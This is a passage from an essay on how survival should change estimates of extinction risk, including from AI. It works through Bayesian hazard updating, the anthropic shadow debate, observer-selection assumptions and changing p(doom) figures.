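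The result changes if neither the forecaster nor the bookmaker can use the money before the next recording. The $80 is then worth something only in the histories where people survive, and in those the promise is worth $84.21. But a consistent forecaster would foresee this and ask for $84.21 from the start, so the price would not change. If they can spend the money before then, the bookmaker makes a profit in every history where people survive, but that profit is only fair payment for having risked the $80.

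## What surviving a dangerous period teaches about the danger

When a forecaster survives and lowers their estimate, some of the danger they feared may be behind them. They may also have learned that there was less danger than they thought, which would give them reason to expect the coming years to be safer too. The survival formula gives the total fall in the estimate without separating these two effects.

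### Risk that has passed

Suppose a forecaster is certain that the chance of extinction is exactly 1% in any year, given that it hasn't already happened. The chance of surviving 50 years is then 0.99⁵⁰, or 60.5%, so their credence in extinction within 50 years is 39.5%. After ten years without extinction, 40 years remain, and their credence in extinction by the same date is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or 33.1%.

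| Safe years so far | Extinction by the original date | Extinction in the next year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5% | 1% |
| 10 | 33.1% | 1% |
| 30 | 18.2% | 1% |
| 49 | 1% | 1% |

This forecaster has learned nothing about the hazard. Their estimate falls only because the original date is getting closer, and next year needs the same precautions as any earlier year.

At the bus stop, by contrast, the chance of a bus in the next five minutes rose as the wait went on. Falk and colleagues have a similar problem about a letter that is 80% likely to be in one of a desk's eight drawers. Cut the Knot's *Diminishing Hopes* solves it by adding two imaginary drawers that are always locked, so that the letter is equally likely to be in any of ten. After four empty drawers, six possible places remain, four of them in the desk. The chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen to 67%, but the chance that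 it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%, because there are fewer places left where it could be. With a constant yearly hazard, the chance for the next year stays the same however many years have passed.

### Learning that the hazard is lower

The blogger Dynomight (2024), in *Datasets that change the odds you exist*, imagines two versions of a dinner party where each guest picks a revolver at random, puts it to their head and pulls the trigger. In one version, half the revolvers are fully loaded and the other half are empty. In the other, every revolver has bullets in three of its six chambers. The chance of dying is 50% either way. But a survivor of the first party knows that their revolver is empty, while a survivor of the second would face the same 50% risk if they spun the cylinder and pulled the trigger again.

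Most forecasters are somewhere in between. Suppose one gives equal credence to a yearly hazard of 10% and a yearly hazard of 1%, so that the first year's risk is 5.5%. The chance of a safe year is 90% under the higher hazard and 99% under the lower one. The likelihood ratio (how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another) is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1, in favour of the lower hazard. After five safe years, the ratio is 1.1⁵, or 1.61. The forecaster's credence in the 10% hazard should then fall from 50% to 1/2.61, or 38%, unless people who could only have observed survival may not count it as evidence.

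| Question | At the start | After five safe years |
|---|---|---|
| Is the yearly hazard 10%? | 50% | 38% |
| Extinction in the next year? | 5.5% | 4.4% |
| Extinction in the next ten years? | 37.3% | 30.8% |
| Extinction by the end of the original ten years? | 37.3% | 18.7% |

The last row shows a fall of 18.6 points. If the forecaster had learned nothing and still thought both hazards equally likely, they would have put the risk over the remaining five years at 22.9%. So 14.4 points of the fall come from risk that has passed and 4.2 from learning. The split depends on the order of the calculation. If you apply the learning first, to the full ten years, it accounts for 6.5 points and the passing of five years for 12.1, because a lower hazard makes more difference with more years ahead.

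The survival formula already includes both parts of the fall. The chance of extinction in the first five years, as judged at the start (H), was 22.9%, so the formula gives (0.373 − 0.229)/(1 − 0.229) = 18.7%. Subtracting something more for learning would count the learning twice.

The 37.3% in the table is also lower than the 43.2% you would get by assuming a 5.5% risk in each of the ten years. Anyone who reaches the later years will have good reason to think the hazard is probably the lower one, so those years add less risk than the first.

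In a thousand histories, 500 would have the 10% annual hazard and 500 the 1% annual hazard. After five years, about 295 of the first group and 475 of the second would still have people in them. Everyone alive would have lowered their estimate of next year's risk to 4.4%, including the people in the 295 histories where it is still 10%. They have made no mistake, because they cannot tell from what they have seen which kind of history they are in.

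### How fast survivors should learn

How much a forecaster should learn from one safe year depends on how unsure they were. Their estimate of the yearly hazard should fall by

variance of the hazard / (1 − average hazard)

The variance is the average squared distance between the possible hazards and their mean. In the example, both hazards are 4.5 points from the mean of 5.5%, so the variance is 0.045², or 0.002025. Dividing by 0.945 gives a fall of 0.21 points, to 5.3%. A forecaster who thought hazards of 5% and 6% equally likely would also start from 5.5%, but a safe year would lower their estimate by less than 0.003 points.

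Statisticians often describe an uncertain hazard with a Beta distribution, which has two parameters, a and b. You can think of them as an imaginary record of a catastrophic years and b safe ones. The expected hazard is a/(a + b), and each real safe year adds one to b, so after n safe years it is

a / (a + b + n)

With a at 1 and b at 99, the expected hazard starts at 1% and falls to 1/110, or 0.91%, after ten safe years. With a at 10 and b at 990, it also starts at 1% but falls only to 0.99% after ten safe years. The original opinion carries as much weight as a + b years of experience.

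When a is 1, the chance of extinction within the next m years is m/(b + n + m). With b at 99, the chance of extinction within 50 years is 50/149, or 33.6%. After ten safe years, the chance for the remaining 40 is 40/149, or 26.8%, a fall of 6.7 points. Over the same ten years, the estimate of the forecaster who was certain of a 1% hazard fell by 6.4 points, though that forecaster learned nothing. A reader who saw only their estimates for the fixed date could hardly tell from the size of the fall which forecaster had learned something about the danger. Asking both about the next 50 years, at the start and again after ten years, would help, because only the uncertain forecaster's answer would change.

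Dynomight considers a real case, the risk of nuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. If the crisis had a 25% chance of escalating, and each year has a 4% chance of another as serious, the yearly risk is 1%. Sixty-two years then pass without a nuclear war. The best guess falls to 0.637% if Dynomight starts with a broad range of possible hazards, but only to 0.986% if the range is narrow. Beta priors with a + b at about 109 and 4,370 would give the same results. Dynomight prefers the broad range because nobody can be sure that the risk of something as complicated as nuclear war is almost exactly 1%. I find that convincing, and it applies at least as strongly to AI.

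The record for AI is short. If a forecaster's estimate of a 1% annual hazard was worth 100 years of experience, three safe years would lower it only to 0.97%. Someone who feared a much higher hazard can learn faster. If their estimate was 10% and worth 10 years of experience, three safe years would lower it to 7.7%.

### The same effect in populations

Demographers see this effect in populations where some people are frailer than others. The frailest die first, so the survivors are hardier on average, and the group's death rate rises more slowly than any one member's risk. In *The impact of heterogeneity in individual frailty on the dynamics of mortality*, Vaupel, Manton and Stallard (1979) developed life tables that allow for these differences and found that standard tables underestimate how fast individuals age.

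The group's rate can even fall when nobody's risk has changed. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, discuss people released from prison, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. Each person might become steadily more law-abiding, or there might be two groups, the reformed and the incorrigible, each with a constant rate. In one of their calculations, 80% of a population has a constant rate of 6% and the other 20% has a constant rate of 1%. The overall rate starts at 5% and approaches 1% as members of the higher-rate group drop out.

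The average frailty of survivors falls at a rate proportional to its variance, just as a forecaster's estimate of the hazard does. Vaupel and Yashin, in *The Deviant Dynamics of Death in Heterogeneous Populations*, give a case in which average frailty is proportional to the fraction of people still alive, so when half the population has died, the survivors are on average half as frail as the population was at the start.

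In a forecast of extinction, possible worlds take the place of people. Worlds with a high hazard tend to drop out early, so the average hazard among the remaining worlds falls even though no world has become safer. An employer who sees that an applicant has stayed out of trouble for ten years is right to think he is probably one of the reformed, even though it could be wrong to conclude from the prison figures that time reforms offenders. A forecaster can reason about our world in the same way, but can't look up what happened to other worlds as an employer can with other applicants.

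Vaupel and Yashin also describe a batch of machines that includes some lemons. The batch's failure rate falls as the lemons break down, even if wear makes the other machines more likely to fail every year. Someone who watched for only a short time would see only the falling rate. Similarly, a survivor's estimate of next year's risk could fall for several years even if the hazard is constant or rising under every hypothesis they take seriously.

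### Danger that has not begun

All these calculations assume that there was already some danger to survive. A forecaster might instead think that AI cannot cause extinction until it passes a threshold of capability it has not yet reached, and that the yearly hazard after that will be either 10% or 1%, with equal probability. Under either hazard, humanity was certain to survive the years before the threshold. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1/1, and the forecaster should still be at 50% for each hazard after five safe years, or after fifty. No risk has passed either, since H is zero.

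Forecasters are seldom certain that the dangerous period has not begun. A forecaster who thinks there is a 20% chance that current systems already pose a 5% yearly risk of extinction should lower that chance to about 16% after five safe years. Those years are weak evidence that the dangerous period has not begun, but if it is still ahead, they are no evidence of how dangerous it will be.

Repeated safe steps towards an unknown threshold can be a poor guide to whether the next step is safe. In an example from the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024), a doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against going higher, but 250 mg and 500 mg are also harmless. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies.

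The patient's mistake is easier to see with numbers. Let the lethal dose be equally likely to lie anywhere up to 2,000 mg:

| Next dose | Chance that it kills, if all earlier doses were safe |
|---|---|
| 100 mg | 5% |
| 250 mg | 8% |
| 500 mg | 14% |
| 1,000 mg | 33% |

Each safe dose rules out that amount as lethal. But the steps are getting bigger, and the range that could contain the lethal dose is getting smaller. If the doctor had initially thought there was a 10% chance that the drug was harmless at any dose, the three safe doses should have raised that only to 13%.

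Grace's example of a boat that may be heading for a deadly waterfall is a purer case, because the first mile of the river carries no risk. The water a mile above a waterfall is equally smooth whether the waterfall is big or small, so passengers can't judge its size from having survived so far. A passenger reassured by that survival makes the same mistake as someone who expects advanced AI to be safe because weaker AI hasn't killed anyone.

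Carlsmith points out that the example depends on your being unable to hear the waterfall in advance. Suppose you would hear a big one from a mile away 70% of the time and a small one 20% of the time. If you hear nothing, the chance that the waterfall is big, if there is one, falls from 10% to 4%. If you hear a roar, it rises to 28%. Either way, you learn this from listening and not from surviving, since you would have been alive at that point in any case.

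Under the rule about expected evidence, if a warning sign would worry you, its absence has to reassure you a little. Carlsmith recalls overhearing someone in 2018 who would accept empirical arguments for concern about AI but only theoretical ones for comfort, and says this is "not how it works". But he thinks some dangers may give little warning, and that things may look fine until shortly before they go badly wrong.

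In a discussion on LessWrong, one worried forecaster expected AI to look great until it "explodes", much as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had looked healthy before its collapse. A critic replied that if a theory allows anything to happen before the explosion, it should lose credibility relative to theories that make more specific predictions about the present. The forecaster answered that the two sides expected much the same in the short term. The forecaster also said they had never thought it very likely that everyone would be dead by now, but that they would count it against their view if people were still alive in 20 or 30 years.

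Survival so far is only weak evidence against a theory that gave extinction by now a low probability. Suppose the forecaster's theory gave it a 2% chance and the critic's gave it none. Someone who considered the two theories equally likely should have lowered their confidence in the forecaster's only from 50% to 49.5%. If the forecaster's theory gives a 90% chance of extinction within 30 years and humanity survives that long, the same person's confidence should fall to 9%. The forecaster must have held those expectations at the time, though, rather than postponing the date each time it passed.

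The critic also had better evidence than survival. They argued that some older theories of AI risk would lead you to expect great difficulty in getting a system like GPT-4 to do what people wanted, but ordinary training had largely managed it. Another participant objected that those theories concern far more capable systems, so judging them by GPT-4 was like judging a theory of Go by its advice on chess. Whether GPT-4 is good evidence depends on how much its successors have in common with it, which we can't learn by counting safe years.

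### Near misses

A year of near catastrophe seems more informative than a quiet one because there was clearly something to survive. A calculation on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests that surviving many such years is evidence that they were less dangerous than people thought, although many people find a long series of near misses frightening and conclude that the next crisis is likely to be fatal. The calculation compares two hypotheses, that a high-risk year has a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe and that it has a 5% chance. The probability of surviving 20 such years is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million, under the first hypothesis and 0.95²⁰, or 36%, under the second. Surviving all 20 therefore favours the 5% figure by about 375,000 to 1.

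Near misses can still be bad news overall, because they show that high-risk years are common. The same calculation uses a version of Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event as one more than the number of times it has happened, divided by two more than the number of times it could have. For a record of 80 years without a catastrophe, the rule gives:

| Near-miss years | Chance that next year is high-risk | Chance that a high-risk year ends in catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe next year |
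|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 50% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 7.3% | 14.3% | 1.0% |
| 20 | 25.6% | 4.5% | 1.2% |

As the number of near misses grows, each one looks less dangerous, but they also look more frequent. The second effect is slightly stronger, so the estimated yearly risk rises, but it always stays below twice what the rule gives for a record with no near misses.

The figure of 375,000 to 1 is correct only if the risk is the same in every high-risk year and the years are independent of each other. Neither is likely to be true of real crises. People may become more careful after a scare, or their weapons may become more dangerous. The same safeguard may also have saved them every time. Suppose the 50% meant an even chance that this safeguard worked at all, so that it would either hold in all 20 years or fail in the first. If the 5% hypothesis had the same all-or-nothing form, the record would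 favour it by only 0.95/0.5, or 1.9 to 1. The near misses would prove that the safeguard worked, but they would be little evidence that a replacement would work too.

The severity of the disaster that was avoided also matters. *We live in the luckiest timeline* lists 42 nuclear close calls and 57 laboratory leaks as possible examples of humanity's luck. A commenter replied that none of the nuclear incidents would have killed more than a quarter of the world's population. If so, those incidents may provide a good deal of evidence about the risk of nuclear war, but much less about the risk of extinction.

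### Looking at the causes

Survival is usually weak evidence about a hazard, and before a threshold is reached it is no evidence at all. There are other ways to study the danger, though. In *Updating in the face of anthropic effects is possible*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere imagines a dinosaur astronomer who has seen many small meteorites and no big ones. A big one would kill every dinosaur at once, so even if 90% of meteorites were big, a surviving astronomer would have seen only small ones.

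The astronomer then travels into space to find out where the meteorites come from. If a company is throwing them and its manual lists a big one next, the astronomer should be alarmed, however good the record has been. If they come from a cloud of small debris, and big meteorites almost never strike in other solar systems, the astronomer can relax. Building a giant laser to intercept meteorites would also lower the risk, and the astronomer could test it on small ones.

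For real existential risks, Sempere suggests looking at how competent the relevant institutions are, how plausible each step towards catastrophe is, and how robust the safeguards are. People can forecast or bet on the early steps because everyone will still be alive to see the outcomes. Unlike survival, this evidence can easily make a forecaster more worried.

A commenter on *Suppose AI assistants similar to Claude transform the economy. Now what?* uses evidence of this kind to argue for some optimism. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known for its warnings about AI, had tried to anticipate everything that could go wrong. The commenter thinks it foresaw many problems that have not appeared so far, as well as most of those that have, though not jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). The commenter tries to remember this when revising their p(doom),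 but doesn't want to rely on reality staying so mild.

Other people have become more worried while surviving. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* raises the same writer's earlier estimate of 3.38%, which was itself reduced from a first result of about 37.5% that seemed far too high. Even if all the danger had passed, survival could have lowered the earlier estimate by at most 3.38 points, and the new one is 14 points higher. Under the limit on large rises, a consistent forecaster at 3.38% would have seen less than a one-in-five chance of rising to 17.42%.

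## Whether people who could only have observed survival may count it as evidence

A forecaster who thinks yearly hazards of 10% and 1% are equally likely can lower the probability of the 10% hazard from 50% to 38% after five safe years, but only if survival counts as evidence. Survival is unusual evidence because nobody could have observed the alternative, and some writers on catastrophic risk have concluded that survivors should learn little or nothing from being alive. If they are right, the forecaster should stay at or near 50% for each hazard, and the survival formula is wrong whenever the hazard is uncertain.

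### The anthropic shadow

Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, made the argument about natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. It has four steps:

1. Scientists estimate how often these disasters happen largely from the traces of past ones, such as craters and layers of ash.
2. A severe enough disaster would have killed our ancestors, so nobody could find its traces in their own planet's recent past.
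3. The records that observers find therefore contain fewer disasters, on average, than the true rate would produce.
4. An estimate based on such a record is too low, and scientists should correct it upwards.

The anthropic shadow is the set of disasters that nobody could discover because they would have left no observers. Ćirković and colleagues note that in a database of Earth's known craters, almost all the largest are old. They argue that the lack of a crater from an object 100 km across in the last million years does not show that such impacts are rare, because nobody would have been left to find it. The problem arises only when an estimate relies on Earth's history. Astronomers can estimate the chance that a passing star will tear Earth from its orbit by studying nearby stars instead.

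Their worked example, which Ćirković (2007) had already used in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, concerns an eruption like that of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Suppose such an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a million years (P), and humans have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Across 1,000 histories:

| What happens | Histories | Histories with observers afterwards |
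|---|---|---|
| No eruption | 500 | 500 |
| Eruption that humans survive | 50 | 50 |
| Eruption that kills everyone | 450 | 0 |

Observers remain in 550 histories, and 50 of those, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. In general, if P is the chance of an eruption and Q is the chance that observers survive one, the share is PQ/(1 − P + PQ). The true chance of an eruption in this example, 1/2, is 5.5 times as large as 1/11. This ratio grows as eruptions become deadlier, without limit as Q approaches zero. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues write that we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

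Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, had applied the same reasoning to the whole cosmos. One of the dangers they considered is vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. They argued that nearly four billion years of life on Earth doesn't even rule out a typical region of space being sterilised every 10,000 years, because any observers would have to be in a region that happened to escape.

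Tegmark and Bostrom therefore looked for evidence that survival could not have distorted, and chose the date of Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If sterilisation were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier than Earth. They concluded from this, with 99.9% confidence, that sterilising events are on average more than 1.1 billion years apart. *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* objects that if catastrophes strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of lasting long enough for observers to evolve doesn't depend on when it formed, so its age is not evidence about the rate.

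Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used human survival as evidence about extinction risk. *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 200,000 years, and surviving that long is about a million times more likely if the natural extinction risk is one in 100 million per year than if it is one in 14,000. But they worried that a species might need a long time to become able to study its own past. If that took the full 200,000 years, every species able to study its past would find that it had survived at least that long, whatever its risk. Under their correction for this effect, those years would then provide no evidence about the risk.

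### Two effects that cancel

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts that observers' records contain fewer disasters than the true rate would produce, but denies that observers should correct their estimates for this. He imagines a planet with one person in each generation. Before each generation there is a chance P of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a chance Q of surviving each eruption. Jack, who belongs to a late generation, knows Q, can count the past eruptions, and wants to estimate P. Thomas argues that if there have been enough generations, Jack should be confident that P is close to the frequency of eruptions in his record.

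The factor of 5.5 gives the record to expect when the rate is already known, but Jack is trying to infer the rate from the record. Suppose he thinks P is either 1/2 or 1/11, the chance of surviving each eruption is again 10%, and he finds one eruption in the past 11 generations.

| Evidence | Its chance if P is 1/2 | Its chance if P is 1/11 | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 11 generations | 0.14% | 39.1% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
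| One eruption, given that none was fatal | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both together | 0.054% | 3.86% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

The middle row contains the anthropic shadow. Among survivors, a record of one eruption fits the higher rate better, because most survivors in a world with the lower rate would have seen none. But people in a world with the higher rate would hardly ever have lasted 11 generations. Their survival is much stronger evidence for the lower rate, and anyone who applies the 5.5 correction has left it out. Thomas compares this mistake to base-rate neglect, as when a doctor reads a test result without considering how common the disease is.

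Jack would also have got 72 to 1 if he had ignored survival and treated eruptions as tosses of a coin that might be biased. The probability of exactly one head in 11 tosses is 0.54% if the chance of heads is 1/2, and 38.6% if it is 1/11. Including the one-in-ten chance of surviving the eruption divides both figures by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

Thomas finds the same gap in the other two papers. The correction by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assumes that humans lasted long enough to become observers, and counts only survival after that point as evidence. But lasting that long is itself evidence of a low extinction rate, and when Thomas includes it, the ratio returns to a million to one. In Tegmark and Bostrom's model, counting the years without vacuum decay puts such events at least 4.5 billion years apart at 95% confidence, which is more reassuring than the 2.5 billion years from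 their indirect method.

Thomas thinks Jack should be confident that P is close to zero even if every eruption is fatal, so that Jack can be sure without looking that there has never been one. An estimate of exactly zero would probably be too low, but that is true of anything that hasn't happened yet. Someone who tosses a coin 1,000 times and gets only tails should think heads very unlikely, though perhaps not impossible.

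### Observers who would have lived either way

Much of the appeal of the anthropic shadow comes from comparisons with fishing. Sarah's net has six-inch holes, so she learns nothing about the small fish in a pond from catching only big ones. Thomas changes the example so that Sarah knows someone designed the net to catch every fish in this pond. The size of the holes is now good evidence that the pond has no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, so this inability can't be what stops her learning in the first. Whether she can learn depends on whether the size of the holes is related to the fish in the pond. Jack's existence is closely related to the eruption rate, because the higher the rate, the less likely it is that anyone would be alive in his generation.

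Thomas then takes death out of the example. Jacob tosses a coin many times to measure its bias. His dog, Gemma, sometimes barks when she sees heads, but this time she never barks. If Jacob hadn't counted the heads, her silence would be evidence that there were few. Since he has counted them, he learns nothing more about the coin from her silence. Toby Crisford had made the same point on the Effective Altruism Forum with a planet where disasters kill nobody but may turn the sky permanently from blue to green. People who still have a blue sky will, on average, have had fewer disasters than the true rate implies. But they can ignore the sky and estimate the rate from the number of disasters they have recorded.

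To test whether death makes a difference, Thomas introduces Jill, who lives on Mars and is in no danger from Earth's eruptions. She would have been alive to see Earth's people die out, so she can clearly treat their survival as evidence. She knows everything Jack knows about Earth, including the number of eruptions, and both know that they both exist. Each also knows which of the two they are. Thomas sees no reason why that knowledge should favour one eruption rate over another, so they should reach the same estimate. The observer who outlives humanity and agrees with the living forecaster on every number is in Jill's position.

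A discussion of *Anthropically Blind*, a LessWrong post that also rejects the anthropic shadow, includes a case in which you learn very little from surviving. A machine tosses several coins and kills you if they all land on their dangerous side. Suppose there are two coins, and you have seen each land that way, but never both at once. However many tosses you have survived, the next could still have a one-in-four chance of killing you. One reply was that the calculation would be the same if that result won you a diamond instead of killing you. You can't learn much from survival here because you already know how the coins work.

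### The firing squad

Philosophers have had the same dispute over whether the physical constants that make life possible need an explanation. In *Universes* (1989), John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, all of whom miss. Leslie thought the prisoner should suspect that they had meant to miss, rather than shrug off his survival because he wouldn't be there to wonder about it if they had hit him.

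Suppose the prisoner thought beforehand that there was a 1% chance the marksmen had agreed to spare him. If they were aiming at him, the chance that they would all miss was one in a million. When he finds himself alive, his credence in the agreement should rise to 99.99%.

Elliott Sober objected that the prisoner can observe the result only if he survives. Given that he is observing it, he was certain to find himself alive, whatever the marksmen intended. The likelihood ratio is therefore one, and his probability should stay at 1%. A bystander could still draw Leslie's conclusion.

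Jonathan Weisberg replied in 2005 that Sober had treated the wrong information as background. Before the shots, the prisoner knows that the only result he could observe is his own survival, but he doesn't know whether he will observe any result. Sober's calculation assumes from the start that he will, so his survival can no longer count as evidence. Thomas finds the same mistake in the correction for the age of our species.

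The bystander also creates a difficulty for Sober's view. Suppose she and the prisoner tell each other everything they know. She then puts the chance of an agreement at 99.99%, while Sober's view requires him to stay at 1% and admit that she is right. If someone offers them a bet on it, their odds can't both be sensible.

Crisford tested the same view by asking what a survivor should do next. You pick at random between two guns, one that fires once in 1,000 attempts and one that fires 999 times in 1,000. You pull the trigger, survive, and must play again. If surviving taught you nothing about which gun you hold, you should be willing to switch for a penny. But players who keep their gun survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 games for players who switch. Jonas Moss, a commenter who had argued that the living must treat their survival as given, gave up that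 position after considering this example.

Will Howard raised a subtler objection in the comments on Rose's 2024 forum post about Thomas's paper. In each round of a game, someone draws a ball from a jar, and the player dies if it is red. After an unknown number of rounds, the player must choose between one more draw and a fixed 10% risk of death. Every player who gets that far has seen only green balls, so those who treat their survival as evidence that the jar is safe will tend to choose another draw, even if their jar is very dangerous. Howard thought this showed a predictable error.

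Some players do make this error, but few survive long enough to make it. Suppose 1,000 players have jars in which 1% of the balls are red, and another 1,000 have jars with 29% red. After ten rounds, about 904 of the first group and 33 of the second are still alive. About 18 of these survivors will die if they all draw again, compared with about 94 if they all take the fixed risk. Howard wrote a simulation of his own game, found that ordinary updating did best, and withdrew the objection.

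### How to count observers

In Jack's world, the number of people who ever live depends on the eruptions, and that number matters in some theories of how to reason about your own place in the world. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who actually exist, past, present and future. Under the self-indication assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from all the observers who might have existed, so you give extra weight to worlds with more people in them.

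The self-sampling assumption leads to the doomsday argument. You are more likely to be among the early humans if only a few people will ever live than if a vast number will, so finding yourself early is evidence that there won't be many more. *Universal Doomsday* (2013) shows that the argument disappears if you count yourself as a random pick from all possible observers, because this gives extra weight to populous worlds, which exactly cancels the effect of being early.

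A commenter named Trammell, replying to Rose's post, worked out what each assumption implies about survival. In his simplest case, the world lasts at most two years and has one person in each. The risk of extinction at the end of the first year is either 1/2 or 1/10, and the two are equally likely. Across 1,000 histories, 500 have the higher risk, and 250 of those reach the second year. Of the 500 with the lower risk, 450 do. Ordinary updating therefore gives someone in the second year a credence of 250/700, or 35.7%, in the higher risk. The two assumptions give:

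| Credence that the risk was 1/2 | In year 1 | In year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling assumption | 57.7% | 35.7% |
| Self-indication assumption | 50% | 35.7% |

Self-sampling and ordinary updating disagree in the first year because self-sampling makes an early observer more pessimistic. By the second year, everyone knows how many people there have been, so the doomsday argument no longer applies and the two methods agree. Self-sampling therefore requires the estimate to fall further than ordinary updating does, which is the opposite of what the anthropic shadow would predict.

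Self-sampling and self-indication do not always agree exactly. If the world might last a third year, someone in the second should put the probability that the risk is high at 39.8% under self-sampling and 35.7% under self-indication. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, found a similar gap, 38.5% against 35.7%, with two planets that each last up to two years. Trammell answered that these gaps are what is left of the doomsday argument. Self-sampling starts with a higher estimate of the danger, and survival has not yet removed all of the difference. In both cases, survivors should still lower their estimate.

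A survivor's probability would stay at 50% only under a rule that first chooses a year, then chooses among the worlds with someone alive in it. Trammell doubts that anyone defends such a rule. Finnveden suggested that it could be a version of self-sampling in which you compare yourself only with people at the same stage of their own civilisation's history. Crisford had considered something similar, assuming many inhabited planets, and found no good way to define the stage. It might be measured in years since a planet formed, since life began, or since people started to speak. He pointed out that Bostrom himself distrusts conclusions that depend heavily on a choice like this.

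Thomas would rather not settle the matter by counting observers. When you toss a fair coin, you give heads a 50% chance without asking how many people will be born as a result. He thinks credences should match known chances in ordinary situations, whatever that implies for an imaginary person who has no idea who they are. He expects some readers to disagree, and they might reject his step from Jacob's coin to Jill's planet because the eruptions, unlike the toss, affect how many people exist. But Finnveden notes that even under self-sampling, Jack and Jill should agree with each other, so a survivor has no special reason to learn less than an outsider. Any claim about these effects should state its assumptions, since *How to Select Observers* (2020) finds that changing the assumptions can alter the effects completely.

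Alexey Turchin, who defends the anthropic shadow, accepts part of this. He imagines that explosions in the cores of planets wipe out life, with a half-life of 100 million years in one universe and 200 million in another. After 4.5 billion years, the safer universe would have about six million times as many surviving planets, so we would probably live on one of its planets. But if every universe has this hazard, he argues, survival can't show that we live in one without it. He is right, but this means only that someone with strong independent grounds for believing in a hazard can still believe in it after surviving, as with the coins that had each landed on their dangerous side.

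Turchin also warns that a system may be close to failure without anyone knowing. An overinflated balloon can last a long time and then burst at the touch of a pin. He worries that the climate may be similarly fragile, and that a fairly small human disturbance could push it past a tipping point. A long record of survival is less reassuring about actions that nobody has tried before.

### If survival were certain

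In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Some people infer that they will always find themselves in a branch where they are alive, an idea called quantum immortality. Miller and Turchin devised a puzzle for anyone who believes this.

Before you go to sleep, you guess the tenth digit of pi, which you don't know. During the night, a machine tosses seven quantum coins. You will wake up only if your guess was right or all seven coins landed heads, and otherwise the machine will kill you in your sleep. The guess has a 10% chance of being right and the coins have a 1 in 128 chance of all landing heads. If you wake, ordinary updating gives your guess a probability of

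0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9/128) = 93%

But if you were certain to wake, waking would give you no evidence about your guess. The guess would still have only a 10% chance of being right, and you should expect to find that the coins had saved you.

The two answers come from different ways of counting. Suppose ten sleepers each guess a different digit, and each has 128 equally likely branches. The one who guessed right wakes in all 128 branches, and the other nine wake in one branch each, so 128 of the 137 awakenings (93%) follow a correct guess. Counting sleepers instead gives one in ten, because all ten wake in at least one branch and only one guessed right. Miller and Turchin describe this as a choice between comparing the people at the end of the experiment and following each person's path through it.

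The 93% becomes a problem if you also believe you are certain to wake. You would then know tonight that tomorrow you will be 93% sure of your guess. By the Reflection principle, you should already be 93% sure tonight, even though all you have done is guess a digit and go to bed. If you accept that you might die, the problem disappears. You have a 10.7% chance of waking up 93% sure of your guess and an 89.3% chance of not waking, in which case your guess was wrong. The weighted average is 10%, the same as tonight's credence.

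Miller and Turchin see three options for a believer in quantum immortality: to give up on estimating the probabilities, to accept that you can predict a digit of pi by going to sleep, or to suppose that events which will help you survive are already more likely to appear around you. They apply the puzzle to someone who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI was never a great danger and a 1 in 128 chance that humanity will escape by luck. In the journal version, Turchin and Miller (2025) conclude that believers in quantum immortality who also expect an AI catastrophe have to reject or go beyond simple Bayesian reasoning about why they will survive. People who think they could really die can still use it, and if humanity survives, they should be 93% confident, given those estimates, that the danger was never great.

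A commenter on *Anthropically Blind* offered a more physical version. You sit for an hour in a sealed box with a radioactive atom whose half-life is one minute, and you die if it decays. Your chance of surviving is about one in a billion billion. If you survive, a believer in quantum immortality will say that you were bound to find yourself alive. Physicists outside the box will suspect that someone forgot to put the atom in, and you would have good reason to agree with them.

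### Doomsday predictions that failed

People have predicted the end of the world for thousands of years, and it hasn't ended. Sceptics often give this as a reason to discount warnings about AI. In August 2026, the forum author who had raised a p(doom) from 3.38% to 17.42% attributed part of the increase to no longer giving that reason any weight.

The author starts from a personal estimate built up from eleven claims about AI, which had risen over the year from about 37.5% to 42.22%. The old method then made three deductions, which together cut the figure by more than a factor of ten. They were for past doomsday predictions that had failed, for the lower estimates of superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and for the calm of AI developers and government officials. The new method drops the deductions for failed predictions and for insiders, many of whom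 now say publicly that they are worried. It keeps the superforecasters, who put the danger by 2050 at 0.88%, but lowers their weight from 80% to 60%, partly because they had given only a 2.3% chance to AI's gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The final figure is

0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

The new calculation would give different results if one part of it changed:

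| Change | Final p(doom) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.4% |
| Personal estimate returns to 37.5% | 15.5% |
| Superforecasters' weight returns to 80% | 9.1% |
| Failed predictions halve the odds in the personal estimate | 11.2% |

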